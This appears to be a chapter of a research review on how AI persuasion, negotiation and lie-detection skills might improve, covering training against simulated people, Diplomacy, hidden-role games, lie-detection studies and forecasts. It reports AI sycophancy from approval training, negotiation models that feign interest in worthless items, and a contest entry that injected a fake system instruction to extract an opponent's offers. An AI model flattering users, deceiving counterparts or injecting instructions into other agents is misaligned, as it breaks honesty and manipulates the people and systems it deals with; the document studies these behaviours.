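OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal caused the problem, because the company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that the model became more persuasive in the sense used here, since persuasion requires changing what people think and a sycophantic model agrees with it. Training on approval may make a chatbot better at strengthening users' existing beliefs without making it better at persuading them of someone else's view. A forecast that treats every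 thumbs-up as training in persuasion would therefore overestimate how much persuasion will improve.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure of whether advice was good, but it takes much longer to collect. If a chatbot encourages someone to put their savings into a bad business, they will click thumbs-up today and may not regret the investment for a year.

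## Training AI against simulated people and other AI systems

Training on simulated people can save developers a lot of money. A model that practises on 1,800 situations, trying each one four times and going through the whole set twice, has 14,400 conversations. If each took 14 minutes and human participants earned £12 an hour, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, one training run would cost about £40,000 in participants' pay. Simulation also lets a model try four opening messages on the same persuadee, which responds to each as if it had heard none of the others. This is impossible with a real person.

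Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained an AI charity fundraiser partly against simulated donors because annotated human conversations are expensive and cover few situations. They supplemented 1,017 conversations between people with 1,000 in which a language model played the donor. In one simulation error, the fundraiser asks how much the donor would like to give, and the simulated donor replies as if it were the fundraiser, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" The program labels this reply as a donor naming an amount.

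A model trained against simulated people or other AI systems may learn what persuades them instead of what persuades real people, which would make the simulation a wicked environment in Hogarth and colleagues' sense. If simulated listeners give in to anyone who repeats a request, a model trained on a million conversations with them will learn to repeat itself.

### Rewards from simulated persuadees

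*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what to reveal to a perfectly rational receiver. Suppose 30 of a dealer's 100 used cars are good, and a buyer will take any car that is at least 50% likely to be good. The buyer will take no cars if he learns nothing about them, and only the 30 good ones if he learns everything. But if the dealer openly adopts an inspection that passes all the good cars and 30 of the 70 bad ones, half the cars that pass are good, so the buyer will take all 60.

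In the experiment, the sender and the receiver were both language models. The sender argued for a claim taken from collections of human debates, and the receiver chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Cheng and You trained a small sender, Llama 3.2 3B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the receiver's position moved towards support. The table shows the average shift over three rounds of messages for one of their two training methods.

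| Receiver | Shift before training (7-point scale) | Shift after training | Gain converted to a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the receiver used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.0 |

The sender also improved against the two receivers it had not trained against, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But even before training, it moved Mistral more than six times as far as Llama. When language models differ this much, a gain against any of them is weak evidence of how much the sender would improve against people.

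Cheng and You did not test the trained model on people. They recruited 45 participants to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the receiver's decisions were reasonable, and on the whole the participants thought they were. Nobody tried to persuade these participants, and the sender in the transcripts was a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

Researchers at Virginia Tech and elsewhere looked for a way to tell which remarks in a conversation work. Their method, described in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, rewards every message separately:

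1. The persuader, a small Qwen model, sends a message. The persuadee, a larger Qwen model with a hidden reason for resisting, replies.
2. The program copies the conversation and asks the persuadee three yes-or-no questions in the copy: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it has become more open to the proposal.
3. For each question, the program takes the probability of a "yes" minus the probability of a "no". The average of the three results, *B<sub>t</sub>*, lies between −1 and 1.
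4. The program discards the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation, and gives the persuader a reward of (*B<sub>t</sub>* − *B<sub>t−1</sub>*)/2.

If the average rises from −0.4 to 0.2, the reward is 0.3. Over a conversation, the rewards add up to half the total change, so a message that wins brief agreement adds no net reward if the persuadee changes back before the end. The persuader also gets a final reward, from +3 if the persuadee accepts the proposal to −3 if it rejects it, adjusted by another model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

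The researchers tested the results on 120 new scenarios about matters such as health, money and work.

| Persuader | Persuadees who fully accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training | 25.8% |
| Trained on changes of belief only | 19.2% |
| Trained on the final reward only | 35.8% |
| Trained on both | 52.5% |
| Trained on both, with twice the weight on changes of belief | 30.0% |

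Training with the extra feedback beat training on the final reward alone by 16.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points on 120 scenarios. The extra feedback helps partly because all four attempts at a scenario often end the same way, and then the model can't learn from the final reward which attempt was better. Changes of belief were a poor target by themselves, because a persuader trained only on them had little reason to ask for a firm decision. It did make persuadees more receptive, and 37.5% accepted conditionally.

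The trained model also did better than the untrained ones against two persuadees that were not used in its training. In a smaller test, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. All the persuadees were language models, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether the results transfer to people.

The strategy the model learned gives a reason to doubt that its results would carry over to real people. It began about 80% of conversations with a question about the persuadee's concerns, and only later proposed plans and asked for a commitment. This suits the simulated persuadees because their designers gave each one a hidden reason for resisting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested real people, deep canvassing also began with questions but worked less well than a basic instruction to persuade. Politics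 differs from the personal decisions in these scenarios, but a simulator built on a theory of persuasion will tend to reward strategies that fit the theory.

### How closely simulated persuadees resemble people

In June 2026, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compared three kinds of simulated persuadee with people who had talked to GPT-5. The first was an ordinary language model told to play a persuadee. The second was also given a description of how beliefs about the topic were related. The third stored those beliefs in a network of probabilities. For this third kind, a language model split each of the persuader's messages into claims, a fixed rule adjusted the beliefs that each claim affected, and the language model then wrote a reply that matched the updated beliefs.

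| Persuadee | Human-likeness score (0–100) | Error in predicting people's beliefs (points out of 100) | Extra change from bare repetition, compared with GPT-5's arguments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 64.7 | 14.5 | +7.6 |
| Language model told how beliefs are related | 64.2 | 14.5 | +9.8 |
| Explicit beliefs | 81.3 | 14.3 | −6.9 |
| People | 80.0 | 15.1 | – |

Another language model, GPT-5.4, produced the human-likeness score by reading 50 conversations of each kind, along with the persuadee's stated belief after every message, and rating how human the persuadee seemed. The score doesn't measure whether a real person with the same starting beliefs would have changed their mind at the same points, or at all. Since real people scored only 80, a score of 81 doesn't mean that the simulator reproduces 81% of human behaviour.

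The prediction error is closer to what a developer needs to know. Seventy-six people reported several related beliefs before and after a conversation, and the researchers checked how well each simulator predicted the results for people with similar starting beliefs. The "People" row shows the error from using one person's result to predict another's. The simulators had almost the same error, although their human-likeness scores differed widely. The researchers consider this test a pilot because it covered only one topic.

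In the repetition test, a crude persuader stated in every message that the proposition was true, or that it was false. This changed ordinary language models' beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the model's belief by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved the same starting belief by less than one point.

Because of this flaw, reinforcement learning against the ordinary persuadee could teach a model to stop arguing and repeat itself. When the researchers ranked the crude persuader alongside five leading AI models, it came second with the ordinary persuadee and last with the one that had explicit beliefs. The ranking involved no human listeners, so it doesn't show which simulator orders the persuaders correctly. The Virginia Tech team guarded against this flaw by instructing persuadees to become permanently resistant to a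 strategy after it had failed more than twice, but their simulator may have other flaws.

Testing a finished model on people is much cheaper than training it on them. If opinions vary by 20 points for unrelated reasons, about 3,100 conversations, split between the old and new models, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point gain. That would cost about £9,000 at the rates used above.

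### Negotiators that practised on imitations of people

When an early negotiation experiment tested its models on people, most of the gain from simulation disappeared. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of people negotiated by text over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each person knew only what the items were worth to them and could score up to 10 points, but both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a model to imitate 5,808 of these negotiations, then improved it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model practised against a fixed copy of the original imitation model. In planning, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated how the negotiation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best expected result.

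| Model | Points against the imitator | Points against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Adding both methods raised the model's score by 2.9 points against the imitator but lowered it by 0.1 against people. The model had learned to bargain hard, often by repeating the same demand in different words. The imitator agreed to a deal 94% of the time, whereas people often chose to walk away with nothing. When people did agree, the model averaged 8.0 points per deal, compared with 6.2 for imitation alone. Lewis and colleagues conclude that training for reward beats imitation in negotiations with people, but when failed deals are counted, only planning by itself did.

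Some tactics the models learned would probably work on people. Without being told to deceive, they sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up as if making a concession.

### Keeping self-play close to human behaviour

Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because, when both models learned from their negotiations with each other (a method called self-play), their language drifted away from human language. To limit the drift in the model that was still learning, the researchers added a round of imitating human conversations after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

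Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go without any human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why it fails when players have to cooperate. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Cooperation depends on shared conventions, and many conventions work equally well among those who share them. For example, two programs trained together could learn to drive on the left without ever crashing into each other, but they would crash in France, where people drive on the right.

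Bakhtin and colleagues studied the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and need allies to make progress. In their version, players could not talk and had to show their intentions through their moves. An earlier program trained by self-play did very well against copies of itself but poorly among players that behaved like people. The researchers' solution was to reward a program for winning while penalising it for straying from human play:

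reward = *u*(*π*) − *λ* · *D*(*π*, *τ*)

Here *u* is the expected score, *π* is the program's strategy, *τ* is a strategy learned by imitating people, *D* measures the difference between the two strategies, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The best strategy chooses each move with a probability proportional to *τ* · exp(*Q*/*λ*), where *Q* is the move's expected score. If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B scores 0.1 more on average, the program plays B 23% of the time with *λ* = 0.1 and 94% of the time with *λ* = 0.02. The program can depart from human habits when a move's advantage is large enough relative to *λ*.

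The resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, some of them experts. Two versions of it had the highest average scores among players who played more than two games. Diplodocus used human data but was not limited to human ideas. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls that it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval power, and that its ideas influenced Zijlstra's own play.

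Cicero, another Meta program, played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how Cicero combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. In 40 anonymous online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero's results are weaker evidence of social skill than they seem. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 later games, but copies of it held three to five of the seven seats, and people held the rest. If all players had been equally good, a copy would still have won 43% to 71% of the games. Players who knew that a program might be present could also tell that it was not human. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites research that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

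### Contests between AI negotiators

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere held a large negotiation contest between AI systems. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 253 entrants wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The entrants could test their instructions in practice negotiations and revise them, so they learned while the model itself stayed the same. The systems then bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that the published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

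Systems instructed to be warm reached more deals, while those instructed to be dominant got more for themselves in the deals they reached. One entry, told to use ruthless tactics, did badly because its opponents kept walking away. In their willingness to walk away, these opponents were more like people than the imitator that Lewis and colleagues had used. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

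Another entry, Inject+Voss, sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. It then used the answers to bargain. In the first analysis, it got more for itself than any other entry, but it was in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on opponents. A developer who trained a negotiator only against other AI systems could easily end up with this trick, but most people would recognise the request as odd and wouldn't fall for it.

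The overall winner, NegoMate, used a method that could also work with people. The model was instructed to prepare before every negotiation by listing its aims, the value of each issue and the point at which to walk away. Negotiation teachers have long given the same advice, but people rarely have time to follow it for hundreds of negotiations in a row.

The researchers also had 259 people negotiate against the entries, for a total of 1,550 negotiations. People's ratings of how the negotiation had felt correlated at 0.54 with the ratings given by AI systems, so AI opponents are a moderately good guide to the impression a negotiator makes. The ratings don't show which entry would get the best price from people. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would take at least 100 negotiations with people per entry, and they had fewer than ten at the time. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot*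 (2025), part of a competition for automated negotiators, also invited people at a conference to bargain against the programs.

### Hidden-role games

The designer of a simulated negotiation knows what each side stands to gain, and the designer of a hidden-role game also knows who is trying to deceive the others. In Werewolf, for example, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers have to identify them through discussion and vote them out. A program can immediately check every accusation against the true roles, over any number of games.

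Knowing each player's role isn't enough to tell whether a given statement was a lie. A werewolf can truthfully report how somebody voted, and a villager can accuse the wrong person by mistake. *WOLF* (2025), a test for language models based on the game, therefore has both the speaker and the other players label each statement. The other players' labels are only impressions, which Loconte and colleagues rank as the weakest kind of ground truth.

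*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that models trained only on the final result did not reliably learn to work out who was deceiving them. A possible reason is that a single win or loss gives little information about how well a model judged suspects. In a hypothetical case where a better way of judging suspects raises the villagers' chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it would take about 800 games with it and 800 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Checking each suspicion against the true roles gives much more information per game. The models improved when the researchers added separate rewards for reading other players and for influencing them.

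We don't yet know whether this skill transfers to human liars. People rated the trained models' play as more competent and persuasive, but such ratings don't measure how often a model recognises a person's lie. Practice against AI may also teach a model signs of lying that don't apply to people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared AI and human players of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, and found the AI players harder to detect. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used a text version of the game Among Us, recommends that future experiments mix people and AI systems in the same games.

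Records of human games include the players' true roles, so researchers could use them to test directly whether training a model on games between AI systems improves its accuracy at identifying human deceivers. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) cites 2024 work in which Yoo and Kim used language models to identify deceivers in human games of Mafia. Even if it did, the model might do worse with ordinary lies, since Mafia players expect deception and most of their lies hide the same fact.

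## Tests of automated lie detection

For more than two decades, researchers have trained programs to detect lies, mostly in written statements. They label statements as honest or deceptive, turn the wording into numbers, and have a program find the combination of numbers that best separates the two kinds. A simple program might count pronouns, place names and words per sentence, while a language model can work on the text directly. Unlike a detective, the program gets the correct label for every training statement, including those it misjudged.

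Such programs are much more accurate than people, who average 54%. In October 2026, Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports and combined the results of 3,653 programs tested on 97 datasets. With equal numbers of lies and truths, average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). More advanced programs did little better than simple ones. The accuracies below are predictions from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the studies. They are higher than 74.4% partly because many datasets have unequal numbers of lies and truths, so only the differences between rows matter.

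| Type of program | Reports | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical models | 116 | 79.9% |
| Neural networks | 70 | 80.2% |
| Smaller language models, such as BERT | 31 | 83.4% |
| Large language models, such as GPT-4.5 | 12 | 78.7% |

Researchers usually trained the smaller language models on labelled lies and truths, but mostly just asked the large ones whether someone was lying. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well large models would do with the same training.

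Programs also do worse on unfamiliar material. Predicted accuracy was 81.1% when researchers tested a program on held-back parts of its own dataset and 76.4% when they used a different dataset. Researchers tested only 24% of the programs in the review on a different dataset. Some programs did much worse than the average, including some that had learned to recognise dishonest opinions but did no better than chance at detecting lies about people's plans.

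About a quarter of the reports used the same collection of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from the travel website TripAdvisor, and the fake ones came from people paid to write them through a website for small online jobs. A program can score well on this collection by telling travellers from paid writers, which won't help it catch a traveller who lies.

### The case for a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues argue that the accuracy of lie detection has a ceiling of 70–75%, because quite different methods all reach accuracies in that range. People who score transcripts by hand for features such as sensory detail are about 70% accurate. Interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

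Individual programs, however, have scored from about 60% to 90%, so the average is not a limit. The methods may also agree because several depend on the same cue, that liars give less detail. The researchers claim only that current research approaches are unlikely to raise the ceiling. Whether other approaches could raise it depends on what keeps accuracy down, and the main possible causes are bad labels, weak cues and old models.

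Wrong labels can make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector is right about 80% of statements, but 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Out of 100 statements, it matches 72 of the 90 correct labels and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, where the detector and the label are both wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore 74%, almost exactly the average in the meta-analysis. For a detector that is right 95% of the time to score this low, about 23% of the labels would have to be wrong.

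The labels that mark statements as lies or truths are often unreliable in this field. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that the researchers could verify. Another 38% relied on participants to lie or tell the truth as instructed, and 26% inferred who had lied, for instance from court decisions or readers' impressions. Predicted accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher when researchers trusted participants to follow instructions, and 5.2 points lower when they inferred lies from evidence such as court decisions. If random labeling errors were the main problem, programs should have done best on verifiable statements. Bad labels may therefore reduce accuracy on real-life lies, but they don't explain why programs don't do better in experiments.

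These estimates are rough. For labels based on people's impressions, the same analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues warn that they couldn't separate the effect of these labels from the effect of the online data where they occur.

There is stronger evidence that cues to deception are weak. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write persuasive arguments for statements and to report whether they believed them. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. None of the usual linguistic signs of lying had a statistically significant correlation with deception in German or English. Programs that worked on other datasets did little better than guessing on these arguments.

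The other datasets had some useful signs of lying or honesty, but these were weak, and their meaning could reverse from one kind of statement to another. Language that a standard text-analysis program rates as authentic was a sign of honesty when people gave opinions but a sign of lying when they described their plans. A program trained on one kind of lie may therefore mistake a sign of lying for a sign of honesty, or the reverse, when it is used on another kind.

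The experiment by Velutharambath and colleagues is an unusually hard test because someone who argues for a claim they don't believe can use the same facts as a believer. Inventing an alibi, by contrast, requires making up events, and the liar may leave out details that a person would remember from a real event. The results show that some written lies contain almost no signs of deception, but they don't show that this is true of all written lies.

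### Language models as judges

Old models could also be part of the explanation, since the meta-analysis covered research only up to the end of 2025 and included few tests of large language models. Some newer models judge better than their predecessors. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 of the hotel reviews, half of them fake. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The table shows the results when they asked only whether the writer was lying or telling the truth.

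| Developer | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: reviews judged honest | Reasoning model: accuracy | Reasoning model: reviews judged honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 54.5% | 94.5% | 67.0% | 57.5% |
| Anthropic | 62.5% | 79.5% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek | 54.0% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 92.5% |

OpenAI's non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1, labeled almost everything truthful. Its reasoning model, o3, did so much less often and was more accurate. But DeepSeek's reasoning model showed more truth bias than its non-reasoning model, so reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the bias. When the researchers mentioned that a review might be deceptive, o3's accuracy rose to 74.5%, matching the average of the specially trained programs, although o3 had no such training. However, these reviews have been public since 2011, so they may have been in the models' pretraining data.

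Velutharambath and colleagues found that truth bias persisted in larger versions of the same models. The models often treated a factually correct argument as an honest one, even though the researchers had told them that the writer's intention mattered more. Asking the models to reason step by step made them too suspicious instead.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether models detect lies better when given a psychological theory of deception. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, received a summary of one of seven theories. In half the tests, they also received relevant passages from the theory's literature. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, trials, descriptions of friends and interviews about cheating. They were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them, about as often as an untrained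 person.

The choice of theory mostly changed how often the models judged statements honest. They judged 32% of statements honest under a theory that honest people offer details others could check, and 88% under a theory that people are honest by default. Accuracy varied only from 50.9% to 58.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also judged statements honest most often.

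In one set of interviews about cheating, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73%, depending on the theory. With equal numbers of lies and truths, a score of 30% suggests that the models detected a real difference between liars and honest students but interpreted it backwards. Correct feedback could fix that mistake, at least for similar interviews.

The newer models therefore haven't clearly exceeded the ceiling, but the evidence is limited. None of these studies used the strongest models available in late 2026, and none trained a recent large model on many kinds of lies. Loconte and colleagues recommend such training, using a large collection of statements in several languages.

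### Faces and voices

A program can also analyze video and audio of the speaker. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 121 clips from real trials and on 320 videos in which people described someone they liked or disliked, lying in half of them.

| Method | Trials | Descriptions of people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given transcripts and a few labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% |
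| Qwen2-VL, an untrained video model | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, given transcripts as well | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Small network trained on video | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| Small language model trained on transcripts | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The network trained on video did best of these methods on the trials but barely beat guessing on the other videos. Defendants have far more to lose than the people in those videos, so their lies may be easier to see. But the trial labels came from the outcomes, and a guilty verdict counted as a sign that the defendant had lied. A program can learn to repeat the juries' mistakes, so these label errors, unlike the random ones in the earlier example, can make a detector look better than it is.

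Training can improve video models. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes a system that beat GPT-4o by 6 to 7 percentage points on each of three video datasets, but the system had trained on the same kind of videos. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that a program using applicants' expressions and head movements judged them much more accurately than human interviewers did.

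*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises an earlier study that reported high accuracy in detecting lies in remote job interviews, based on only four participants. With so few people, a program can learn their individual habits, which don't help it judge other applicants.

### Lies that a chatbot has rewritten

Liars can also use AI to rewrite their stories. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on true and invented personal stories, and it classified 78% of new ones correctly. They then asked people and Llama 3.3, an open language model, to rewrite stories so that the detector would change its classification. Both had to keep the meaning and approximate length of each story. They had up to ten attempts and saw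 the detector's classification and confidence after each one.

| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look honest | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The researchers had chosen only stories that the detector classified correctly with high confidence. Their analysis suggests that Llama made much the same changes to every story, and that those changes happened to signal honesty. People used signs of lying more deliberately than Llama did.

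Llama's best attempt at disguising a lie came after an average of only 2.4 tries, so it needed little feedback from the detector. This matters because a liar outside the laboratory would rarely see the detector's score. The result fits the hypothesis behind the hidden-role test *WOLF* that AI's ability to deceive grows faster than its ability to detect deception, though one detector and one rewriting model can't establish a trend. Developers could train detectors on rewritten lies, but those detectors might then flag honest statements that a chatbot has polished.

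### When lies are rare

Even a detector as accurate as the average program would make many false accusations where most people are honest. If 5% of 1,000 insurance claims contain a lie, and a detector is right 74% of the time about both lies and truths, it would correctly flag 37 of the 50 false claims but also wrongly flag 247 of the 950 honest ones.

| | Judged honest | Judged a lie |
|---|---|---|
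| 950 truths | 703 | 247 |
| 50 lies | 13 | 37 |

The detector flags 284 claims as lies, but only 37 of them, or 13%, are. It would have to be 95% accurate for half of its flags to be correct. It is more useful for deciding which claims to leave alone, since fewer than 2% of those it classifies as honest contain a lie. An insurer could then examine the 284 flagged claims more closely, as long as it doesn't treat a flag as proof.

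Programs rarely adjust well to unequal numbers of truths and lies. When 90% of statements were of one kind, the average program in the meta-analysis had an accuracy of 83.6%, below the 90% it would have reached by always giving the more common answer.

In 2025, Markowitz and Levine tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, on recorded interviews with students about cheating. It judged more than three-quarters of the students to be liars. When the share of cheaters was realistic, with most students honest, it was right only 15.9% of the time. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that the AI was far less accurate than people.

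### People who receive an AI's verdict

A common safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects accuracy. They had 373 people each judge ten statements about events such as car accidents and operations. Each statement appeared beside a verdict that seemed to come from an AI detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that they were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

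The performance measure was the chance that a randomly chosen truth received a higher honesty rating than a randomly chosen lie. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Detector alone | People who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right 89% of the time | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Right 54% of the time | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the accurate detector did worse than they would have by copying it, and people with the poor detector weren't significantly more accurate than it was. The accurate verdicts probably still helped, since unaided people do little better than chance, but the experiment had no group without advice to confirm this.

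Participants were especially reluctant to accept accusations. When the detector called a statement a lie, they rated it an average of 19 points more honest on a 100-point scale than the detector had. When it called a statement honest, they rated it only 5 points less honest. They also departed further from the detector's most confident accusations, partly because even someone who ignored the detector and always chose the middle of the scale would depart furthest from its most extreme ratings. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, attributes the pattern to people's dislike of accusing others. Participants also received a fixed payment, so they earned nothing extra for being right.

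The researchers cite an earlier experiment that had a similar result with a real detector. The program alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments.

People who choose to consult a detector may trust it more. In an experiment with money at stake, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues found that people rarely accused others of lying without a detector's support (*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*). When participants could ask for the detector's verdict, 31% did, and most of them followed it (Neuroscience News, *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception*). Offering a detector therefore increased accusations. If the people who ask are already suspicious, human oversight may do little to stop false accusations.

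### AI that asks the questions

All these detectors judge statements that someone else obtained. An AI interviewer could look for better evidence by asking for details, comparing the answers with records and returning to contradictions. Such questioning can help a lot. When human experts interviewed people about cheating, students who merely watched the interviews could usually spot the cheaters. The ceiling of 70–75% may therefore apply only to statements as researchers usually collect them, and better questions could raise it.

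Asking questions that a liar hasn't prepared for is a promising way to detect lies. For *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024) had 30 people memorise a false identity, then interviewed them and 30 honest people. Someone who has learned a false date of birth may hesitate when asked for the matching star sign, while an honest person can answer at once. The researchers measured delays and mistakes, which a computer can record more exactly than a human interviewer can.

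In their paper on advice from AI, Loconte and colleagues cite a study that used transcripts of interviews with unexpected questions. Ordinary readers told lies from truth correctly 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. Programs that analyzed the answers, but did not choose the questions, reached 69.4% using signs of lying drawn from theory and 77.3% using signs found in the data.

Before modern chatbots, security researchers built automated interviewers that asked travellers a fixed series of questions and used sensors to look for signs of stress, which honest travellers may also show. *Interviewing Suspects with Avatars* describes the results as promising but mixed.

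Language models can adapt their questions to the answers. *Truth Under Pressure* proposes a system for online lenders in which a model writes questions based on an applicant's personal details, to make rehearsed answers less useful, and a separate program looks for lies. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model conducted typed interviews of about an hour and asked three to five follow-up questions about unclear, inconsistent or otherwise revealing answers. The aim was to learn about the participants rather than catch them lying, but an interrogator also needs to notice inconsistencies.

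It is unclear whether AI asks good follow-up questions. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes one study in which GPT-4 drew out less detailed feedback than a fixed list of questions, and two others in which AI's follow-up questions led to deeper answers. Interviewees can also adapt to AI interviewers. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) draws on comments from job applicants who had memorised answers for AI interviewers or had a chatbot write them. A remote AI interviewer might end up questioning another AI system.

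Practice could improve an AI interviewer, as it may improve people. *Using large language model–based artificial intelligence (AI) suspects* (2026) reports an experiment with 78 interviewers in which people practised the strategic use of evidence on AI suspects. It found preliminary evidence that the training carried over to interviews with human mock suspects. A developer could also let an AI interviewer practise on simulated suspects but, as with hidden-role games, what it learned might not apply to people.

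No published experiment seems to compare an AI's accuracy when it conducts an adaptive interview with its accuracy when it reads a transcript of somebody else's interview. Such an experiment would not need to be very large. If the AI were 70% accurate when reading transcripts and 80% accurate when interviewing, about 290 interviews in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

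## Arguments and calculations about how fast AI social skill could grow

Forecasters were arguing about AI persuasion before chatbots could hold much of a conversation. Some expected fast progress because persuading someone is a short task with a quick result, while others expected slow progress because language models rarely get to practise on people. Experiments from the past two years can be used to test many of the assumptions on both sides.

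### The case for fast growth

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well and might become powerful before AI systems can carry out plans that take months. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Persuasion is a short task. Learning to do well in a conversation of minutes or hours is much easier than learning to act in the world over days or years.
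2. Feedback is plentiful. Developers can compare versions of an ad, or pay people to talk to a model and report their opinions.
3. Models can start by imitating proficient human persuaders.
4. The attitude a listener expresses is a good short-term proxy for success.

The first premise holds for stated opinions, which models can shift in 15 minutes. The second is also true. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, over 500 times the number used to train the reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. But that reward model increased the persuasive effect of open models by only 2.3 percentage points and that of commercial models by 0.6. Nobody has yet published a test with millions of conversations.

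Imitation has turned out to matter less than the argument assumed, because AI already out-persuades expert humans in writing and would probably learn little from copying them. Barnes also had doubts about the fourth premise, because people's answers right after a conversation are short-term and may not match what they believe. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is mildly reassuring. AI had a larger immediate effect than human persuaders and was still ahead five to ten months later, so the immediate answers were at least right about which side was more persuasive.

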